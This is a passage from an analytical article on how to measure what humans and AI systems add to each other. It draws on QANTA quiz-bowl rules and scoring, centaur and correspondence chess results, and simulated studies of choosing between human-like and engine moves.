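If teams can recognise good AIs, the draft tends to give weaker humans stronger partners, so a team's win record does not measure how well it uses AI. Suppose two teams each have one AI, whose errors are unrelated to the humans'. Both teams keep the humans' answer in 95 per cent of the cases where only the humans are right, and adopt the AI's answer in 90 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right.

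| | Weaker humans, stronger AI | Stronger humans, weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 30% | 55% |
| AI alone | 75% | 60% |
| Team | 76.9% | 78.2% |
| Augmentation gain | +46.9 | +23.2 |
| Complementarity gain | +1.9 | +18.2 |

This works very well as a handicap because it shrinks a 25-point difference between the humans to about one point, so the two teams would win about equally often. But a researcher who tried to rank the teams by skill at using AI would get opposite answers from the two gains, even though the teams are equally good at it.

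The draft also affects how organisers assess AI builders. In 2026, QANTA planned to recognise the system that most improved human accuracy and the one that teams chose most often, with versions adjusted for overall accuracy. An AI that every team wants will usually play with weak humans, who have the most to gain, so its effect will look larger than if the organisers had assigned it at random. To correct for this, they would have to adjust for the humans' strength as well as the AI's accuracy.

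The opening round gives the fairest comparison. No team has a record yet, so all are tied, and the 2026 rules break ties at random. In 2025, players also knew the AIs only by nickname at that point, so a strong team was as likely as a weak one to get a good partner. Organisers could get the same benefit in later rounds by assigning AIs by lot and giving weaker teams a head start in points. A researcher can subtract the head start afterwards, although a team that begins ahead may take fewer risks.

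### Delayed images and smaller systems

On a 2026 tossup, human players see an image while the moderator reads the accompanying text. Computers get the image only after the moderator finishes that text, a delay QANTA describes as an allowance for human reaction time. QANTA's *Human Teams* (2026) tells players that their AI teammate "sees the same clues you do", though it gets the images later.

If the moderator reads 150 words a minute and a painting comes with a 25-word passage, the humans see the painting up to ten seconds before the AI does. A human who recognises it and buzzes in that time beats an AI that never saw it, so the result does not show that people are better at interpreting images. The delay also grows with the length of the passage, while human reaction time does not, so a long passage gives people a larger, unjustified advantage.

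Researchers can measure the effect of the delay without new games by rerunning the same AI on the same questions, with each image supplied at the start of its passage. If the AI would have buzzed correctly before the human did, the human won because of the delay.

The rules also treat humans and computers differently when an answer is too general, such as "Roosevelt" for Theodore Roosevelt. The moderator always prompts a human to be more specific, but the tournament director decides on the day whether computers get the same chance. If they don't, some of their recorded errors will be answers that a person would have been allowed to complete.

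The 2026 competition for AI builders has a different handicap, which offsets the advantage of running a very large model. If V is a system's raw score, S its size and C the largest size allowed in its class, QANTA calculates the adjusted score V′ as follows:

V′ = V × (1 − S/C)

The smallest class allows systems of up to 500 megabytes and the middle class up to 6 gigabytes. Suppose two systems compete in the middle class, one of 4.5 gigabytes with a raw score of 60 and one of 1.5 gigabytes with a raw score of 40. The larger system keeps a quarter of its score, or 15, and the smaller one keeps three-quarters, or 30, so the smaller system wins despite its lower raw score. A system at the size limit scores zero.

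How the organisers measure size can matter as much to a system's score as its accuracy. They add 100 megabytes to submissions in the format of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to make them comparable with submissions that have to include more set-up software. In the smallest class, a 200-megabyte system therefore counts as 300 megabytes and keeps 40 per cent of its score instead of 60. For a system made of a prompt to an existing model, they add the size of the prompt to an estimate of the model's size. The top class has no fixed limit, so the organisers have to choose a value for C before they can use the formula.

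This deduction is reasonable for rewarding efficiency, but a researcher studying complementarity needs the raw score. An AI teammate's small size doesn't help a human team answer a question, and the AI's solo score has to reflect what it could have answered. The same applies to a tie-break on QANTA's leaderboard, which gives precedence to the cheaper model when two buzz at the same point.

### When it pays to look

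For each part of a 2026 bonus, the humans agree on an answer and then decide whether to look at the AI's. A right answer earns 10 points if they do not look and 5 if they do. A team that looks can also abstain, which earns 1 point if neither the humans nor the AIs had the right answer. There is no penalty for a wrong answer.

Let p be the team's chance of being right without looking and q its chance of being right after looking. If we ignore abstention, not looking is worth 10p points on average and looking is worth 5q. A team should therefore look only if

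q > 2p

A team should look only if doing so would more than double its chance of being right. A team that is at least 50 per cent sure should never look, however good its AIs are, because no chance can exceed 100 per cent.

Under the 2026 scoring, a team that matched the 2025 averages, with 42.8 per cent right before seeing the AI answers and 81.7 per cent after, would earn 4.28 points per part if it never looked and 4.09 if it always did. The two totals would be equal if a right answer after looking earned 5.24 points, which is close to the 5 points it earns now.

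But teams decide one part at a time, and they can do much better by choosing when to look at the AI answers. In 2025, about half of the first answers were confident, and these were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the rest. After seeing the AI answers, unsure teams were right roughly 70 per cent of the time, estimated from how often they adopted an AI answer and how often the AI was correct. A team that looked only when unsure would earn about 7.8 points on each confident part and 3.5 on each of the others, for an average of about 5.6, well above either fixed policy.

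With 10 points at stake for a first answer, people might try harder than they did in 2025, which would raise p and make looking less worthwhile. Under QANTA's 2026 rules, the captain also has only five seconds to discuss the AI answers with the team. Players might not have time to check the explanations, which could lower q.

Abstaining rarely helps a team that has a plausible answer. Suppose the humans and both AIs have given the same answer, and its chance of being right is x. Answering is worth 5x and abstaining is worth 1 − x, so the team should abstain only if x is below 1/6. If there are three different answers, each with chance x, abstaining is worth only 1 − 3x, because the team gets nothing for abstaining if any of the three was right. The limit then falls to 1/8. With the 2025 averages, even perfect use of abstention would add at most 0.18 points per part to the 4.09 for always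 looking.

It matters more on questions that seem hopeless. A team that has a 5 per cent chance of being right and expects no help from its AIs can look, abstain and earn 0.95 points on average, against 0.5 for giving its own answer. Whenever p is below 1/11, looking earns more on average than giving its own answer, even if the AIs are certain to be wrong.

### What a decision to look reveals

A team that follows the simple rule decides whether to look based on how much it expects the AI to improve its chance of being right, relative to its chance without help. A team that is 60 per cent sure of its answer will not look even if it believes its AIs are right 99 per cent of the time, while a team that gives itself a 10 per cent chance will look even if it expects that to raise its chance to only 25 per cent. A researcher who took looking as a sign of trust would wrongly conclude that the second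 team trusts its AIs more.

To learn what a team thinks of its AIs, a researcher also has to know p, which players could state before deciding whether to look. If a team consistently looks when its stated p is below 35 per cent and doesn't when it is above, it seems to expect about a 70 per cent chance of being right after looking. That figure includes the team's confidence in its ability to choose between two AI answers. The researcher should leave out very hard questions, since a team may look at the AI answers to those only to earn the point for abstaining.

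Organisers could also randomly vary the reward for answering after looking. If the reward is 8 points, a team should look when q is more than 1.25 times p. If it is 3 points, q has to be more than 3.33 times p. If a team looks when the reward is 8 points but not when it is 3, on questions of similar difficulty, it probably estimates that q is between 1.25 and 3.33 times p. Small stakes and tight time limits would make individual decisions noisy, so this would take many questions.

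Rates of AI use in 2026 cannot be compared with those from 2025, when teams saw both AI answers on every part for free. If the 2025 teams had looked only when they were unsure or had no answer, they would have used AI on about half the parts instead of all of them. Their adoption rate on those parts would have been very high, because unsure teams adopted an AI answer 96.3 per cent of the time, while adoption in the 2025 data as a whole ranged from 28 to 86 per cent. The teams could therefore have appeared to use AI less and trust it more without any change in what they thought of it.

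The reliance rates would change too. Gor and colleagues list 666 cases in which the humans' first answer was right, but the humans were unsure in only 34 of them. If teams looked at the AIs' advice only when unsure, they would rarely have a right answer to give up, so researchers could hardly measure over-reliance. Under-reliance would seem to fall from 3.9 to 1.1 per cent, because about 30 of the 39 errors came from teams that were confident in a wrong answer. There were 178 cases of such confidence, and in 2026 those teams would have little reason to look. They would miss any help the AIs could offer, but none of these cases would count as a refusal of good advice.

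Researchers can recover some of this by running the AIs on every part, including those where the team did not look at the AIs' answers. They can then count the wrong answers that a team kept when an AI had the right one. They should report these missed opportunities separately, because a confident team that declines to pay for advice has not rejected any particular answer.

### The 2026 tournament

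For the June 2026 tournaments, one at the University of Maryland and one online, QANTA invited players to compete against "other human–AI pairs, solo humans, and AI-only systems", which would supply the human-only and AI-only scores needed to measure complementarity. But the rules require every human team to have at least one computer player, so it is unclear how solo humans would fit. A person could effectively play alone by muting the AI on tossups and never looking at its bonus answers.

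QANTA planned to announce the winning computer systems on July 7, and EMM-QA (2026), a workshop on efficient question answering with text and images, included a results session on July 11. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for the human teams, the solo humans or the AI-only entrants, so it is not yet clear whether the mixed teams beat either kind of solo player, or how often they paid to look.

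The available figures come mostly from automatic tests of the AI systems. Das and Provath report the highest overall score on the leaderboard, 0.402, with the nearest competitor at 0.370. They also say that human participants accepted 33.8 per cent of recommendations, but QANTA's leaderboard lists the same figure for the same entry as the simulated player's adoption rate, so it is almost certainly not evidence about people. Das and Provath also report 37 wins and 78.4 per cent accuracy for their tossup system, but don't say who the opponents were.

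If the organisers publish results, researchers will have to separate accuracy from points. With the 2025 averages, a mixed team that always looks would answer 81.7 per cent of bonus parts correctly and earn 4.09 points per part. Humans who play alone would answer only 42.8 per cent correctly but earn 4.28 points per part. An AI-only entrant would answer 59.4 per cent correctly, if it matched the 2025 average for an AI picked at random, and would earn 5.94 points per part if it received the full 10 for each right answer. The mixed team would be the most accurate but come last on points. A test of complementarity should use the share of right answers, or give every right answer the same number of points.

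### Odds in chess as an exchange rate

Chess players have long used handicaps, known as odds, to make uneven games competitive. The stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece (piece odds) or with less time on the clock (time odds). If an engine and a human each score half the points when the engine starts without a knight, the missing knight offsets the engine's advantage over that human.

Elo ratings can express this difference as a number. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

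1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose the engine would score 99 per cent on level terms, 90 per cent without a pawn and 50 per cent without a knight. These scores correspond to rating differences of about 800, 380 and 0, so in this pairing the pawn is worth about 420 points and the knight about 800. Odds also make the difference easier to measure. At 99 per cent, the human might draw only two of 100 games, which is too little to estimate the difference precisely. Near 50 per cent, a small change in strength changes the score much more.

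The exchange rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Halving an engine's time from an hour may hardly weaken it, while halving a human's from two minutes can be disastrous. Piece odds also depend on how the engine plays. An engine that calculates against perfect replies may evaluate a position without its knight as lost and simplify it, while one designed for odds games would keep the position complicated to give the human more chances to make a mistake. The second engine could give larger odds to the same person without being stronger in ordinary games.

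The 2026 bonus scoring also puts a value on help, since a team gives up half the value of a right answer to see what the AIs think. A team's decision to make this trade shows what it expects from the help, while odds games show how much a handicap actually changes the results. A quiz team that overrates its AIs will make the trade too often, which will make the AIs look more useful than they are.

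Time odds could measure what a human adds to an engine. A centaur with 30 minutes could play the same engine with 30 minutes, then with one hour, then with two. If the centaur scored 50 per cent against the engine with two hours, the human would have helped as much as quadrupling the engine's time. If it scored 50 per cent when both sides had 30 minutes, the human would have added nothing measurable. The researcher would need to check that the engine plays better with more time, because otherwise matching an engine with four times as long would show very little.

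## What centaur chess tournaments showed about the human contribution

In the best-known centaur tournaments, teams brought their own people, engines and computers, and the organisers recorded who won. Centaurs did not play against their own engines, so the results show how mixed teams fared against unaided machines, but not whether a winning team owed its success to its human or to better equipment.

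### From León to freestyle chess

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess. Each player used a PC with a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov recalled in the *New York Review of Books* in February 2010 that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before the León match. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

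The matches had only four and six games, so some of the difference may be luck. Both players had a computer and no computer played alone, so the match could be evidence that engine help narrows the gap between two people, but not that a person with an engine plays better than an engine alone.

Freestyle tournaments let engines compete on their own against mixed teams. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them, the PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008. They were played on an internet server run by the company ChessBase. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team, and use any number of computers, engines and databases. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

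Two versions of Hydra, a machine built for chess, entered the first event in June 2005, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. Neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four teams left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs with three computers had beaten the grandmasters. The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, far below grandmaster level.

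In his essay, Kasparov concluded from this that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. By process he meant the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

This explanation is plausible, but Kasparov judged the amateurs' process only by its result, and they might also have won through luck or better equipment. Later events offer a rough check, since a team with a better process should keep doing well. ChessBase reported that Cramton reached the final of the eighth event, but the first five events had five different winners. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a former champion won again for the first time in the sixth event, in 2007. That champion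 was Vasik Rajlich, playing with his wife Iweta, a chess master. He had also written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, so his success does not isolate the human contribution either.

The sixth event also produced the best result for an unaided machine. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor computer called Mission Control finished first among 112 participants in a qualifying stage. But it came sixth in the final, and neither stage was long enough to show whether Mission Control was stronger than the best mixed teams.

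### Regan's comparison of moves

Since a tournament result can depend on a few games, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* updates a 2010 version of the study using Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013. It compares 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the PAL/CSS events with 849 performances by engines in the same years. Of the engine performances, 425 came from international computer tournaments and 424 from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines.

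He used three measures, leaving out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead:

- Move matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's choice.
- Average error is how much value the moves lose, on average, according to Stockfish.
- Scaled error adjusts this for how far ahead or behind a player is, because people make larger errors in unbalanced positions.

In move matching, freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If freestyle teams and engines had played equally well, each group would have taken about half. On both error measures, freestyle performances took slightly less than half of the top places.

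A team can match the engine's moves more often than another team and still have a higher average error. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 70 of 100 moves and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 30, for an average error of 0.03 pawns. Another matches it on only 60 moves but loses half as much on each of the other 40, for an average error of 0.02. The second player's moves that differed from Stockfish's may have been almost as good.

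Average error is therefore the better guide to playing strength, and on that measure the study gives no sign that freestyle teams were ahead. Their higher rate of matching the judging engine's moves might come from how they used engines. A team that consults three engines and plays the move most of them prefer will probably agree with a fourth engine more often than any one of the three does. Regan replaced Rybka with Stockfish as the judge because many teams had used Rybka, but this would not remove the effect of consulting several engines.

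However, the error comparison may be unfair to the freestyle teams. Regan traces their shortfall to the CEGT matches, in which engines made smaller errors than in other computer events. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while a freestyle team had at most 70 to 110 minutes. The freestyle data also include engines that entered alone, such as Hydra and Mission Control. And Stockfish spent no more than about 20 seconds on most moves, much less than the players did, so it may have counted some moves better than its own as errors. Regan argues that it can still detect differences in overall quality.

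The study places freestyle play at about the level of the best engine play of 2005 to 2008. It does not show whether the humans raised or lowered that level, because Regan could not compare the same engine with and without a human.

### What the organisers did not control

Hardware ranged from laptops to Hydra's 32 processors. Stronger hardware did not always win, since Kasparov reports that Hydra was no match for a strong human with a relatively weak laptop. But when a mixed team with three computers beats a single engine, a researcher can't tell how much of the advantage came from the extra computers. To find out, the researcher would need to test the same computers without a human, using a fixed rule to choose among their moves, just as a quiz team's two AIs would need to be tested without their human teammates.

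Opening preparation raises a similar problem. A team that studies an opening for weeks may win with a move it found before the tournament. This is a human contribution, but a programmer could store the move in an engine's opening database and get the same benefit without a human at the board. Teams also differed in size and organisation. ChessBase reported that one team blamed its failure in the third event's tie-breaks on not keeping to "a strict division of tasks", and that its members planned to play separately next time.

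Finally, the entrants chose to take part, and people who enjoy working with engines or own powerful computers were probably more likely to enter and to come back, so their results do not show how much an ordinary chess player would add to an engine.

### Which skills predicted success

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed the same people across different formats. They identified 112 players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017, including the PAL/CSS events and later ones on the sites FICGS and Infinity Chess, and added their conventional games since 2000. In the engine tournaments, people selected the engine, adjusted its settings and supplied its databases, and the engine chose every move.

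| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Human's chess rating | Predicts wins and losses | Predicts slightly fewer losses | No clear effect |
| Engine's rating | Not applicable | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Player's earlier results in the format | Not tested | Predict more wins | Predict fewer losses |

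In conventional chess, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur chess, it had no detectable effect on wins. Players whose earlier centaur results were one standard deviation better won more often, by 7.6 percentage points. Skill at centaur chess was unrelated to skill at conventional chess, which fits the amateurs' victory in 2005. Stephen, one of the winners, had a master's degree in statistics and worked with databases, according to his and Cramton's account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*.

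The study also provides good evidence of augmentation. The players made unusually bad moves, as judged by a later version of Stockfish, only 16% as often in centaur games as in conventional ones. But Krakowski and colleagues compared players with others in the same format, so they did not test whether centaurs beat engines. An engine's rating may have had no clear effect because everyone could download a very strong one, so the engines differed little in strength, though a player without one would probably still have lost.

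A player's earlier results are also an imperfect measure of skill with machines. Someone with an unusually powerful computer would do well in one tournament and probably in the next, and the researchers did not control for hardware. As an alternative measure, they counted how many different engines each player had used, and found that players who had tried more engines lost fewer centaur games. This makes it more likely that some players are better at working with machines, but keen players may both try more engines and buy better computers.

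The researchers also checked for self-selection. In 2005, the average rating in centaur chess was 2,462, close to the 2,487 in conventional chess, and their findings held for 2005 to 2008. However, everyone in the sample had entered at least one centaur or engine tournament, so the check provides little information about the strong players who never entered one.

### Draws in correspondence chess

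The longest record of centaur play comes from correspondence chess, in which players may think for days about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Wins used to be common. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses, as Jon Edwards, the 32nd champion, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Recent finals have looked very different:

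| World championship final | Games finished | Draws | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10, all after a player's death |
| 34th (as of August 2026) | About 57 of 105 | All | None |

*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) reports the results of the 32nd final. Four players tied for first place with two wins and 14 draws each, and all four beat the same player, who lost 13 games. Edwards won the title on a tie-break, 68.25 to 68. One of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

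During the 33rd final, posters in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) suggested that the only wins might come from a player miscopying an engine's move or withdrawing. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records that all ten wins followed the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. In the 2026 report of the same name, Tani wrote that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

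These results show roughly when differences between strong centaurs became too small to see. The ICCF (2011) was already discussing draws at its congress that year. Edwards, writing in 2023, places the decisive change in the previous two years, when neural network engines took over. The championship results are consistent with this, since the 32nd final was the last in which anyone won a game through play.

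Titles are also a poor measure of what people add. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026, Neuhardenberg*, counts 841 new correspondence titles in 14 months, against 462 in the 12 months before, so the monthly rate rose by more than half. Easier requirements or a larger number of suitable tournaments could produce such a rise even if the players did not improve.

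A tournament full of draws shows that one centaur can rarely beat another, but it does not prove that the humans contribute nothing. Both sides have a human and an engine, so if every human prevented one engine mistake per game, all the games could still end in draws. To find out whether the humans help, an organiser would have to enter some engines without human partners.

### The case that people still contribute

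Edwards argues that humans do contribute. His best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines rejected it even after days of analysis, but when he moved the position forward to a sacrifice four moves later, they confirmed that he was winning. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice and knew where to look. He proposed the idea and the engine checked it, so neither had to solve the whole problem alone.

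This is a convincing example of complementarity on a single move, but it comes from a win that Edwards selected. A fair assessment would also count the times he overruled his engines and chose a worse move. Edwards attributes his victory over Lobanov partly to Russian players' lack of powerful computers. His own two servers could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second.

The example also predates the newer engines. Edwards now thinks the main hope for humans may be slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns, where engines struggle to plan far ahead. He illustrates this with a game from the 32nd final in which he spent dozens of moves trying to force a weakness. The plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw, so he tried something else. The game was drawn after 119 moves.

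Edwards challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with correspondence players to prove it. That experiment would be useful, but it would take far more than the 16 games each player gets in a 17-player final. If an unattended engine lost 3 per cent of its games and a centaur lost 1 per cent, a researcher would need about 760 games by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

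Organisers could make such differences easier to detect by changing the scoring or the starting position. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate at around 98 per cent in many tournaments and describes a 78-game trial that began in November 2025. In the trial, a player who finishes a drawn game with more material can get three points to the opponent's one. This scoring separates the players, but it may also reward them for keeping material that does not help them win.

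A test could also use unbalanced openings and keep the ordinary scoring. The Top Chess Engine Championship uses such openings to get more decisive games, according to The Spectator Australia. The ICCF has started a similar trial, according to a post in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*. If a centaur and an unattended engine played each opening twice, once with each colour, neither would benefit overall from the imbalance. With the same engine, hardware and thinking time on both sides, any lasting difference in their scores would come from the human. Some researchers have sought similar control by simulating centaurs or limiting engine help.

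## Experiments on who should choose the move

Researchers can simulate a centaur by replacing the human with a program that plays like a human. The same partners can then play thousands of games against the same opponent, together and alone, which was never possible in the freestyle tournaments. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built such a team from two neural networks.

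Maia, a program trained on human games to predict the move a person would make, stands in for the human. This version imitates players rated about 1900, who are strong but below master level. Leela, the machine partner, learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither program calculates ahead. The team plays any move they both propose, and when they differ, a third program, the manager, picks one of the two moves.

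In a real centaur, the human both proposes moves and chooses which one to play. Separating these tasks lets the researchers change who chooses while keeping the partners the same.

### Choosing between two proposed moves

In the main experiment, the partners were about equally strong, and the opponent was a version of Stockfish with a very shallow search. The researchers tested each player or team in 1,000 games, starting from 500 opening positions and playing each with both colours. The score is the average result, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half:

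| Who chooses the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result with a deeper search | 0.501 |
| Manager trained on outcomes | 0.5435 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

The expert manager is a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluates both moves and picks the one it rates higher. Even when the manager used its shallowest search, the team scored well above Maia alone. A team whose manager picked at random scored between the two partners, so switching between partners was not enough to produce the gain. By Ferrario's theorem, a chooser can't do better than the better of two options on any single decision, but a team that switches between partners during a game can win when each partner would have lost alone.

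Whether this is complementarity depends on who counts as a member of the team. The expert would score 0.942 against the same opponent if it played its own moves with its deepest search, so anyone who had such an expert would let it play. The experiment therefore shows how well a manager can use the differences between two partners, but not that a team with an expert manager is worth forming. This objection doesn't apply to the trained manager, which can only choose between Maia and Leela.

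### Why chess knowledge soon stops helping

The expert with the shallowest search achieved about three-quarters of the best expert's gain over Maia. Shoresh and Loewenstein think deeper search added little because the expert rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose one move forces a win if the team finds five exact follow-up moves, and the partners find each one 80 per cent of the time. The team will complete the sequence in 33 per cent of games. A quiet alternative that gives the team an expected score of 0.6 would be better, but a strong expert rates the first move as a certain win and picks it.

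This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving the expert a model of how its partners play. The available moves were probably not the main limit, because the approximate oracle scored 0.799 with the same two partners.

The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played the game out from each move, with the current manager making the later choices, and used the results to train the next version. These results therefore reflected the partners' later mistakes. The manager was given the position but not the two proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner tended to do better in similar positions.

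Shoresh and Loewenstein call its lead over the expert significant, with a Z score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 2.95. That figure fits a comparison with the weakest expert, which scored 0.4775. The same calculation gives about 1.9 for the lead over the best expert, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96. This calculation treats every game as won or lost, so it may understate the evidence if many games were drawn. The trained manager had also practised against the opponent it faced in the test, which gave it another advantage.

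The researchers examined what the trained network had learned. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had shown it how pieces move. They found no sign that it predicted the partners' moves. They infer that a manager needs some knowledge of chess, and that a human centaur with none would probably fail. Krakowski and colleagues found that a higher chess rating did not bring more wins in centaur games, but everyone in their sample could play, so their result is consistent with this inference.

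A person would find it hard to copy what the manager learned. The researchers tested features that a chess coach might mention, such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move. No single feature separated the positions that suited Maia from those that suited Leela. A manager based on a weighted sum of the features always chose the same partner, while a deep network that combined them in more complicated ways scored 0.47.

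The trained manager achieved 36 per cent of the possible gain, which is the difference between Maia's score and the oracle's. No real decision-maker could achieve all of this gain, because the oracle plays out both moves knowing exactly how the opponent will reply. The same is true of the oracle for muting in quiz bowl, which no real decision-maker could fully match.

### When the partners are unequal

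Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone still scored about half the points. With the weakest of these three, both managers scored higher than Leela alone, but the expert now did better than the trained manager. So a manager that knows the partners does not always do better than one that knows chess. With the two stronger versions, neither manager improved on Leela's score.

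Even in the most unequal team, the oracle still beat Leela by a wide margin while choosing Maia's move only rarely. Maia's useful contributions were important but few, which makes them hard to find. Suppose the partners disagree on 30 moves in a game, and Maia's move is better on three of them. A manager that judges 80 per cent of disagreements correctly will, on average, choose Maia's move rightly 2.4 times and wrongly 5.4 times. These choices help the team overall only if the average gain from a right one is more than twice the average loss from a wrong one.

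### What one or two engine moves are worth

If a few decisions matter most, a player may need help only on those. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the value of such help in order to understand cheating. Two copies of Stockfish, both limited to a rating of 1500, played each other. A helper at Stockfish's maximum setting of 3190 could replace one or two of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games:

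| When the helper steps in | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| When the gain passes a fixed threshold | 0.656 | 0.762 |
| When waiting is expected to bring no more | 0.705 | 0.822 |

Without help, White scored between 0.51 and 0.515, so a single random replacement made almost no difference. Five random replacements raised the score to only 0.585, which was lower than the score with one replacement chosen by the threshold rule.

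Under the threshold rule, the helper compares its own move with the moves White would probably play. If it has one move to give, it steps in the first time its move would raise the expected score by at least 0.205. If it has two, the first threshold is lower, at 0.141, because the helper will still have another move in reserve. The rule's weakness is that the threshold stays the same throughout the game, even though a chance worth passing up on move 12 may be the best one left on move 40.

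The stopping rule takes this into account:

Help now if U ≥ V + θ

Here U is the expected gain in the final score from replacing the current move, V is the expected gain from waiting for a later opportunity, and θ is a small margin set by trial and error. If U is 0.15, V is 0.20 and θ is zero, the helper should wait. Late in the game, when V has fallen to 0.06, it should act on the same gain. Keren estimated V from 100,000 recorded games, using the largest gain that came up later in each one. This overstates the value of waiting, since a helper can't know which later chance will be the largest, but a negative margin can correct for it.

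By the Elo formula, White would be expected to score 0.705 if rated about 150 points above Black, and 0.822 if rated about 265 points above. This is a large augmentation gain for so little help, but it is far from complementarity, because the helper would win practically every game if it played all the moves itself.

People would probably gain less than the engines did. Players rated about 1500 on the website Lichess scored about 0.08 less on average from positions where they had an advantage than engines did from similar positions. Keren subtracts this difference from the result for one move and gets 0.63, which he calls a conservative estimate. But the difference grows with the advantage. From positions on move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, engines scored 0.81 and people scored 0.64. If the helper's move often creates a large advantage, 0.63 could be too high.

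### Advice for a player who will make mistakes

Keren's helper estimates when to step in from games between weak players, but the move it supplies is still a strong engine's choice. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, change the move as well. Their method recommends the move that gives the best expected result if the human plays the rest of the game. If Q(s, a) is the player's expected score after making move a in position s, and V(s) is the expected score if the player chooses unaided, then:

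Gain from advice = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the player gets help only once, the best advice is the move with the highest Q. An engine's first choice may have a lower Q, because the engine rates moves assuming perfect play afterwards.

To estimate these values, the researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an input. They simulated the rest of the game from 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings. For players rated 800, the human-adjusted move beat Stockfish's move by more than 2 percentage points. At 2400, the difference was about 0.3 points, because strong players can follow up on more of the engine's moves.

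The advantage also depends on how often help is available, since a player who will soon get help again doesn't have to handle the position alone. For players rated 800, the adjusted moves did better than Stockfish's when the program replaced up to half of all moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only up to about 5 per cent, and Stockfish's moves did better beyond that.

The researchers also tested the method on 20 people from local chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each person played ten games after an adjusted move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after an ordinary human move, in random order. They had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, and their opponent was a program that imitated players of a similar level. Below a rating of 2000, people did significantly better after the adjusted moves than after either alternative. In the weakest group, the lead over Stockfish's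 moves was more than 35 percentage points. Above 2000, people did equally well after the adjusted moves and Stockfish's.

These gains are much larger than in the simulations because the researchers selected 100 positions in which they predicted a lead of at least 20 points. They explain that random positions would have required tens of thousands of games. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists for real players, but not how much it would add to an ordinary game. Selecting for large predictions also tends to favor positions where the model overestimates the lead, which may be why the predicted lead disappeared among the strongest players. With 100 positions and three kinds of move, people played each combination only about twice, so a few unusual positions could have strongly influenced the results.

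Other chess research has similar findings. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences of moves that most players cannot follow. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an "uncharted waters" effect, in which players did worse after following a suggested move, even though the suggestions were highly accurate.

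This complicates any measure of reliance based on an engine's evaluations. Suppose a weak player who will get no more help rejects Stockfish's move for a simpler one. A researcher who treats Stockfish's choice as the right answer would record under-reliance, even if the simpler move gave that player a better chance of winning. In centaur chess, where the engine is available on every move, Stockfish's choice is a more reasonable standard.

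### Engines built for a weaker partner

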